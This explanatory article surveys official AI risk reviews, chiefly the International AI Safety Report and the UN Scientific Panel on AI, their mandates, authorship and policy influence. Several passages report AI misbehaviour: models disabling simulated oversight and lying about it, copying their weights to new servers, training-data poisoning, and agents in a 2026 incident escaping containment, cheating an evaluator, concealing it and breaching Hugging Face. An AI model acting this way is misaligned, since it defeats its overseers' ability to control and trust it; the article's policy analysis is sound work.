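# Official and intergovernmental reviews of AI risk and their governance recommendations

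## What counts as an official review of AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce text, images, predictions, decisions or actions. Governments want its benefits in medicine, science and public services, but they also worry about fraud, cyberattacks, job losses, biased decisions and systems that people cannot control. Since the late 2010s, many governments, parliaments and international organisations have asked experts, committees or auditors to investigate these concerns and publish their findings.

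An official review of AI risk is a published examination of AI risks or their governance that a government, parliament, public authority or international organisation commissioned, mandated or carried out. Governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and voluntary practices that shape how people build and use AI. A review can be official even if independent researchers write it, as with the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead that report after an international summit in November 2023, according to The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. A company's published safety policy for its own models and a think tank's study are not official reviews.

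### Three kinds of review

Official reviews differ most in what their authors are allowed to do. In a scientific assessment, experts summarise the evidence for policymakers, but their mandate bars them from recommending policy. The UN General Assembly set up the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The Safety Report is under a similar restriction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote its second edition, had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented only on technical points in the draft.

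Governments sometimes fund reviews of AI risk that make no policy recommendations. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives a reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments need assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from politics to be believed. The UN panel's co-chairs made a similar argument in July 2026, saying that recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

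In practice, the line between scientific assessment and policy advice is thin. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option", which is hard to read as anything but mild advice. Its report is still a scientific assessment, because a review's type depends on its mandate rather than the tone of a sentence.

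An advisory report fulfils a mandate to recommend measures to a named government or institution. One example is *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published in September 2024. The Secretary-General convened the Advisory Body's 39 members for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations".

A follow-up review examines what happened to earlier recommendations. A special committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published recommendations on AI in April 2018. In October 2020 another Lords committee, the Liaison Committee, took evidence on them. The UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020) describes this as the first follow-up of its kind on a special inquiry committee's work. The Liaison Committee reported on 18 December 2020, and the government replied on 22 February 2021, according to the UK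 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* record. The UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) shows that the committee also told ministers to coordinate their AI policy better. Follow-up reviews often include new recommendations, which may also go unheeded.

### Terms that recur in the reviews

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that people can adapt to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5, which can write a letter or a computer program, clearly qualifies. Bengio and colleagues also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of that type to predict how proteins interact or to design new peptides. A program that only examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease does not qualify. A regulator can test such a program on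 its single task, but nobody can list in advance all the tasks a chatbot might perform.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models lose the label as newer ones appear. In July 2026, Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, was a frontier model. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a policy dialogue that month said several governments wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after Washington put Fable 5's release on hold. The label can also carry legal consequences. Under an executive order of June 2026, US officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process, so outsiders have little chance to check how they decide which models qualify.

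An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little human supervision. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it. In summer 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces a brief on that breach.

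Hard law consists of binding rules such as statutes and treaties. Soft law consists of non-binding ones: principles, codes, voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act is hard law, and its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. But the EU has put off the Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, so a binding rule on the books may not yet bind anyone. The US order of June 2026 is soft law for developers. It invites them to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before release, and it rules out any compulsory licence. (It does bind the federal agencies that have to run the scheme.)

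A governance gap is a risk or activity for which the needed rule, institution, information or skill is missing or does not work. One such gap is in information about the safety of frontier models. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and the Panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Drug companies, by contrast, face independent assessment of their products.

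Another gap is in who takes part. *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), reports that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives by 2024, while seven had joined all of them. This count measures membership in selected initiatives rather than influence, and it can become outdated. On 1 July 2026 the Panel repeated the figure of 118, via another UN agency, as the number of countries outside the major discussions. Within a week, all 193 states had seats at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) in Geneva.

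### The evidence dilemma

Any government that wants to close such gaps must either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. It arises because new AI capabilities appear within months, while researchers need longer to measure their effects on crime, jobs or security.

Acting early can entrench a measure that does not work. Firms spend money to comply, officials build careers around the rule, and it becomes hard to remove even when it turns out to target the wrong thing. Suppose a legislature had imposed safety duties on any model that reached a certain score on a public test. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Panel. Such a rule would soon have covered far more models than the legislature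 intended, including some that scored well because they had memorised published answers.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who would rather wait for more evidence before regulating AI. When California considered a bill on advanced models in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of the mass-casualty harms it was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. That is a serious test, because a rule for AI models alone adds little safety if a would-be attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine.

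Waiting to act is most harmful when the damage can't be undone. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A government that waits for proof that such a model is dangerous will have no way to withdraw it.

The evidence can also change faster than the reviews do. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio said at the launch that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By September he was pointing to the Hugging Face breach as a case in which a misaligned goal (one that the people in charge did not intend), the capability to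 pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. This does not refute the February judgement, since people did stop the breach and the Panel does not predict severe loss of control. But a minister who relied only on the February text would have been badly prepared for the summer.

Casper and colleagues add that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can keep that evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold much of the information outsiders would need and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If the evidence of harm sits in company files, a government that won't require disclosure until it has seen that evidence will wait indefinitely. The paper concludes that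 governments should start with rules that produce information.

The same paper compares today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where demanding proof can be a delaying tactic. That comparison seems weaker. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry denied it. The episode is a reason to watch for insincere doubt, but it offers little guidance on what to do when the evidence does not exist yet. The argument about disclosure does not depend on the comparison. Many of those who want to wait could accept a duty to disclose, because it commits a government to so little. Casado's test, read literally, would block even that, since a new disclosure duty would depart from the existing rules.

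Commissioning a review lets governments act before they commit to a rule. A review costs little, binds nobody and can shorten the time between the arrival of evidence and a decision. The governments at the 2023 summit started the Safety Report so that institutions could respond to risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood. A review can also have people who disagree work on the same text. Casper and the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 edition, although Casper's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* disputes Kapoor's case against acting on speculative risk estimates.

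None of this removes the dilemma. Reviewers depend on much the same company data as everyone else, and a government can order a review to put off a decision. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the government wants advice or delay, so what it later does with the recommendations is better evidence of its motive.

### Five grades of uptake

Uptake is what the addressee did with a recommendation. For example, a hypothetical advisory report might recommend that a government pass a law requiring AI developers to report serious accidents with AI agents to a public office within three days, and that it pay for investigators to staff the office. Two years later, the government's uptake could receive any of five grades.

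| Grade | What happened in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Carried out | The law is in force, developers report under it, and investigators work in the office. |
| Carried out in part | The law is in force but the office has no investigators, or the government set up a voluntary reporting scheme instead. |
| Accepted without action | Ministers agreed in a written reply. There is no bill and no budget. |
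| Rejected | Ministers replied that existing cybersecurity law is enough, and they changed nothing. |
| Unanswered | Ministers neither replied nor acted. |

A government's actions count for more than its reply to a recommendation. If ministers reject a recommended law but a later government passes it, the grade becomes "carried out". A public consultation on whether to legislate still counts as "accepted without action", because it gives developers no new duties. If parliament passes the law but postpones the reporting duty, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, the grade is "carried out in part" until the duty applies.

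The grades do not show whether an advisory report led to a law, because ministers may have planned the law before anyone recommended it. Establishing that link takes separate evidence. Scientific assessments are not graded because they contain no recommendations, but they can still influence law. For instance, the incident-reporting provisions of California's SB 53 draw partly on the Safety Report, according to the dialogue summary by Tanner and colleagues.

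### Main reviews, 2019 to December 2026

- April 2019: EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*
- June 2019: EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*
- December 2020: House of Lords Liaison Committee, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*
- March 2021: US National Security Commission on AI, final report
- October 2023: OECD, review of how countries had implemented its AI Principles
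- December 2023: the Advisory Body, interim report
- May 2024: the Safety Report, interim edition
- May 2024: House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, report on the governance of AI
- May 2024: European Court of Auditors, special report on the EU's AI ambitions
- September 2024: the Advisory Body, *Governing AI for Humanity*
- November 2024: Financial Stability Board, report on AI and financial stability
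- December 2024: US House of Representatives, Bipartisan Task Force on AI, report
- January 2025: the Safety Report, first full edition
- June 2025: *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*
- February 2026: the Safety Report, second edition
- July 2026: the Panel, preliminary report
- September 2026: the Panel, brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control
- November 2026: the Panel, brief on capacity-building, by the date in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN Innovation Network listing

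## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report for that purpose. An interim edition was published for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before one in India. The series is based on a political agreement, not a treaty, so it will last only as long as some government is willing to host it.

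### Who writes it and who decides

The secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and gives the writers operational support, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition credits nine people at the Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. The British government commissions, hosts and publishes the report, and the Crown owns the copyright. Britain is also one of the governments that nominate advisers. Its officials maintain that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first full edition, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

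Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, most of them at universities and research organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Specialists outside the team read early drafts of the sections. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, to senior advisers such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The Report lists 18 companies among the industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products it assesses. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate", so reviewers could not require changes.

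Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which is separate from the UN's Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one representative, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). The countries include China, India, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The nominees give only technical feedback. They can tell the writers that a number is wrong or a study is missing, but they can't remove a finding because it embarrasses their government. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, but they don't approve the Report this way, so no government has committed itself to anything in it.

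The writers share discretion over the content, but Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for it, which presumably means that he settles disagreements they cannot. This would worry anyone who thinks he has already made up his mind, since he has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The text offers some reassurance, because its judgement on loss of control is hardly alarmist and it includes a disclaimer that the Report may not represent the chair's own views. But the protection against a one-sided report comes from the mix of people Bengio recruited, and another chair could recruit differently.

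### A narrower second edition

The 2025 edition covered most of the common concerns about general-purpose AI. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* lists environmental damage, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, manipulation of public opinion and biological attacks among the report's subjects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and his team dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They kept "emerging risks", meaning risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities".

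Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for narrowing the report. The evidence dilemma is worst where scientists understand least, so a careful synthesis is most useful there. A narrower report would also complement the work of the UN's Panel, which was to cover the broader social effects.

The label fits some chapters better than others. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are clearly frontier risks, but the edition also has chapters on job losses and human autonomy. The autonomy chapter covers companion apps with tens of millions of users and people who think less critically because they rely on AI tools, neither of which requires a frontier model. The choice of topics therefore seems to reflect a division of labour with the UN more than a strict test of what is emerging.

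That division initially left a gap. The Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covered human rights and the environment, but for the five months before its release, neither series offered a current international assessment of AI and privacy.

The 2026 edition added four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel, such as passenger aircraft, which got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stopped getting faster. The report treats all four scenarios as plausible and assigns them no probabilities, so a finance ministry can use them to test a plan but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for each one.

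Two short "key updates" appeared between the two editions. In the foreword to the first, published in October 2025, Bengio wrote that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered AI capabilities and their implications for risk. It reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. Bengio called the update a "bridge" to the 2026 edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

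The October update had reported that models had become more capable, but said little about whether defences had kept up. The November update, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered what developers and governments were doing about the risks. It reported that developers had got better at training models to resist malicious instructions, but that sophisticated attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. It also reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could give an attacker a way to trigger unwanted behaviour later.

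### How the writers handle disagreement

The chapter on loss of control is a good example of the Report's method. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues describe both views without picking a side or estimating a probability.

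The International AI Safety Report identifies three conditions for a loss of human control over AI. An AI system would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. According to the report, most of the disagreement is about how each of these conditions will develop.

In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, and agents lost track of long tasks. The International AI Safety Report concluded that early signs of the relevant capabilities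 existed, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

This is more useful than a poll of opinions because a reader can see which condition an optimist and a pessimist disagree about, and can check a year later whether it has been met. Its weakness is that "some experts" could mean one in ten or nine in ten, and a government would prepare differently in each case.

The International AI Safety Report does give figures on other questions. It cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI developers were to make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while generalists with a strong forecasting record gave 8%. The generalists' figure rose to 18% when they were asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the gap therefore came from different expectations about what AI would soon be able to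 do. Readers of the loss-of-control chapter would benefit from the same kind of information.

The International AI Safety Report states its confidence in words where incidents provide direct evidence. It judges AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because the task is well within AI's capabilities and several sources describe criminals using it. The report thinks AI contributed only to a limited extent to the theft of data and passwords, and that other causes mattered more.

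### Why it recommends no policy

The Report's official reason for not recommending policies is that it exists to synthesise evidence that helps others make policy. The list of nominating governments suggests a more practical reason. China, the EU and the UK regulate AI quite differently, and their nominees could hardly have put their names to a text criticising one of those governments' choices.

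Despite the restriction, the Report contains some advice. Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential" and write that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid change. The restriction did not apply to the ministers who contributed forewords, and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw used his to argue for fair access to computing power and data. The Report itself does not choose between measures. For example, it describes incident reporting as one way of gathering evidence but does not recommend that any government require it.

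### The missing American name

The United States did not back the 2026 edition and is not among the 29 countries it lists. Both key updates of late 2025 counted 30 countries without naming them, which is consistent with the US having dropped out. Bengio confirmed at publication that the US had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. American officials gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce, whose name is on the 2025 edition, did not answer a journalist's question about the decision.

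The US may have disliked the report's content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general. The circumstances suggest a general withdrawal. Vice President JD Vance had signalled a change in American policy at the Paris summit, a few weeks after the first full edition came out. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance. In January 2026 the US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. It may still have objected to a particular passage in the report, but it would probably have named the passage if that were the main reason.

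The American refusal seems to have had little effect on the Report's substance. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT still wrote parts of it, the large American developers still reviewed it, and listing a country never meant that its government endorsed the findings. But the refusal does weaken the Report's authority. Many of the leading developers are American, so rules based on the Report's evidence would matter most in the United States, where officials who would rather ignore it can now point out that their government never signed.

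### What governments have done with it

Praise for the Report is much easier to find than a government decision based on it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the Report in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026. The page also names Australia's nominee to the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and the Australian organisations that reviewed the draft. It documents a modest use of the Report, passing the findings on to the public, but is no evidence that ministers changed anything.

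The summits are weak evidence of the Report's influence. The first full edition was ready for Paris in February 2025, but France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards investment. Discussion of the Report ended up in a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Before the India summit a year later, the chair's office promised that the findings "will inform discussions" there, in a release reproduced in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the summit would showcase the Report. Both statements date from before the summit opened, so they are evidence only of what the sponsors hoped for.

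California's SB 53, with its incident-reporting rules, is still the best candidate for an example of the report having real influence. But the evidence for this link is a second-hand account by Tanner and colleagues, and a citation in the bill's own documents would be stronger.

Researchers who write about governance cite the Report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, refers to the February edition and the UN Panel's preliminary report in the same note, as though they were two parts of one evidence base. People who worked on the Report also work on other official projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists Bengio on the steering committee and staff of a Singaporean government agency in the secretariat. Stephen Casper was in the Report's writing group and Sören Mindermann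 was its scientific adviser. They could easily carry ideas from one document to the other, a kind of influence that nobody could trace from the footnotes.

### How quickly it ages

Bengio and colleagues call reviews like theirs "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Two statements in the February 2026 edition of their report illustrate how quickly the field is moving.

A table in the edition lists maths and science problems that "require novel insight" among the things that, according to most experts, general-purpose AI could not do. On 21 July 2026 *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the recent solution of a longstanding open problem in mathematics. By December AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in the subject. The table's claim was already a little doubtful in February, because the same chapter mentions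 AI systems that had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. It reasonably attributes such advances partly to the way researchers had combined the models with other software, but the algorithms were still new.

The other statement, made in February, was that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish. The closest case was an intrusion that an AI developer described in November 2025, in which its models did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating with one another before the July attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. On 23 September the Report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, reversed the February statement when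 he told the UN Security Council that "uncontrolled AI agents autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

The cyber statement fairly summarized the evidence available when the writers stopped collecting it, but it went out of date about five months after publication. The report has so far appeared once a year. If the next edition also comes out in February, the official text available to governments will by then have been wrong on this point for more than half the year.

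The key updates were meant to prevent this gap, but they seem to have stopped when they were most needed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which officials also revised in June 2026, still lists only the two updates from 2025, and no others appear to have come out by December. The UN Panel's September brief on AI agents filled part of the gap.

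The February edition's statements about what AI could not yet do are out of date and are worth checking against a newer source. The three conditions in its loss-of-control chapter still worked well enough in September, when Bengio used them to analyse the Hugging Face breach.

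## The UN Scientific Panel on AI

The Panel has a firmer institutional basis than the Safety Report because the UN General Assembly created it and decides whether it continues. The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel in September 2024. According to the United Nations, world leaders agreed to one the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, so at that point no country, including the United States, objected strongly enough to ask for one.

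### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (Resolution 79/325, 2025) provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year they present a non-prescriptive report at the Dialogue. They may also issue thematic briefs, shorter papers on single issues, when they think it necessary. The co-chairs update the Assembly on the work up to twice a year and hear governments' views on it.

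The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research. The resolution gives it no power to question a company, demand documents or inspect a model. It also limits the Panel to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and any malicious use of chemical and biological technology that concerns the military.

The Panel's mandate could end before its current members' terms expire on 11 February 2029. The General Assembly may decide on the Panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

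### An open call and a contested vote

The Secretary-General ran an open call for members and recommended a list of 40 to the Assembly. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration". The Assembly had ruled out UN employees and allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The final list covers 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

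The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had demanded the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and warned the UN against trying to regulate or stifle AI. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports the American view that AI governance is not for the UN to dictate.

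The Panel cannot regulate anyone, because it may not recommend rules, so the objection is wrong if taken literally. It makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might lead to, since its reports go straight to the Dialogue, where governments discuss rules. The vote didn't keep Americans off the Panel, because members represent only themselves. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both from the United States, are among the 40 members.

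Two other delegations raised narrower points that have held up better. Ukraine abstained because, it said, the Russian member helped manage a leading state-owned bank and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### Three months' work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Between those dates, it held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half. Her remarks come from the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. The report includes figures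 only up to May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its *Preliminary Report* very quickly for a group of 40 people who had never worked together. According to its web page, the report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. The Panel calls the text a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that little had happened yet. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

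The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Nine officials from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office served as rapporteurs, and three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting. Those three answer to the Panel on substance and to the university on administration.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", meaning without new money, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, did so. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these contributions. The later dispute over donors therefore arose partly from the Assembly's decision to make an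 independent body rely on voluntary funding.

### What "broad consensus" means

The Panel bases its preliminary report on "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It says that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous").

Ressa described the process differently at the launch. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, the text moves towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on", though the disclaimer suggests that this is not literally true.

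The written disclaimer is the safer guide, because all 40 members signed it. But Ressa is probably right that negotiation softened the text. A government should expect the report's strongest claims to be milder than some members wanted, though it can't tell which claims were softened.

### Why the co-chairs would not recommend policy

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked for recommendations, and one asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. The co-chairs declined to give any each time, saying that advice would politicise their evidence.

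Bengio gave the fuller argument when an AFP reporter compared the Panel with the UN's climate panel, which spent decades explaining the science while emissions continued. He answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and that people who had seen the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries had advised keeping the two separate. Members who want to argue for a policy can do so elsewhere under their own names, as he and Ressa do. Ressa gave the more practical reason that a report that prescribes nothing is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike.

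The AFP reporter's objection still has some force, since a government that dislikes the evidence can ignore a description even more easily than advice. The Manushya Foundation, a civil-society group, made the same complaint more harshly, calling the report a "citation collage" and comparing its hands-off approach to Pontius Pilate's. But the foundation objects more to the mandate than to how the Panel has carried it out, and only the Assembly can change the mandate.

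The separation was also less clear at the launch than on paper. The Secretary-General opened the event by telling governments not to wait, then left out of respect for the Panel's independence. When asked how to bring urgency to Geneva, Ressa listed independent assessment, national safety institutes, technical secondments for regulators and incident reporting. She presented these as levers the report describes, but a listener would have taken them as recommendations.

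### The breach at Hugging Face

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is a harder test of this division of labour because it covers a recent event on which people wanted a verdict.

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

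OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, adds that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and that they broke into Hugging Face in order to cheat on a test. They stole no customer data, and both companies have since strengthened their safeguards. (AI software wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.)

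This account includes all three of Bengio's conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment. The agents were trying to succeed on the test, whereas OpenAI wanted to know what they could do within the rules. They were skilled enough to escape the test environment, which failed to contain them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) draws two lessons from this. It calls the immediate lesson an ordinary one, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel is more concerned that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them and a readiness to knowingly break safety rules and cover it up.

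The brief explains that training can do this because developers reward a model for a high score on some measure of success. The model may score well without doing what the developers wanted, which is called reward hacking, or interfere with the scoring itself, which is called reward tampering. Either way, training strengthens the behaviour that earned the reward, and a more capable model is better at finding loopholes and hiding its use of them.

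### Defining and predicting loss of control

The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's older definition also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The breach does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped it. Whether it meets the Panel's depends on what counts as "reliably". OpenAI's restrictions failed more than once over a period of weeks, so it is hard to call them reliable.

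The Panel treats the breach as a warning about one possible route to loss of control and reserves the phrase "severe loss of control" for something worse. That reading is sensible, but the definition doesn't make the threshold clear. A country that copied the definition into an incident-reporting law would have to add how long a failure must last or how much damage it must do.

The Panel's brief gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. Like the Safety Report, it records that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible, and it adds that no reliable estimate exists. But it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. People stopped these agents, but that does not guarantee they could stop more capable ones.

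A minister therefore knows that the mechanism has been demonstrated, but not how likely the extreme case is. That is enough to justify asking developers how they contain their test environments. It is little help in deciding how much to spend on preparing for the extreme case, and the Panel could not have offered more without inventing a probability.

### Whether the brief stays non-prescriptive

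The Panel's brief makes no recommendations, in the sense of telling a particular party to take a particular action. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger and offers their practices as possible options, without telling any government to adopt one. The Panel notes that civil liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it, can put some of the cost of unsafe activity on those responsible. The difficulties it lists are proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover.

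The publicity was less restrained. The press release quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News presented this as a call for action, which appears in Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and that headline alone would lead readers to think that the UN's scientists had made a demand.

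Even Lu's sentence is too vague to count as a recommendation. Nobody could measure how far it has been adopted, because it doesn't specify who should adapt which safeguard, and almost any government could claim to be adapting safeguards already. The Panel makes similar statements in its preliminary report, writing that the thing to evaluate "must be the deployed system", with its tools and users, and that dialogue between developers and states needs more sustained processes. These are opinions about good policy, but they are not specific enough to be proposals.

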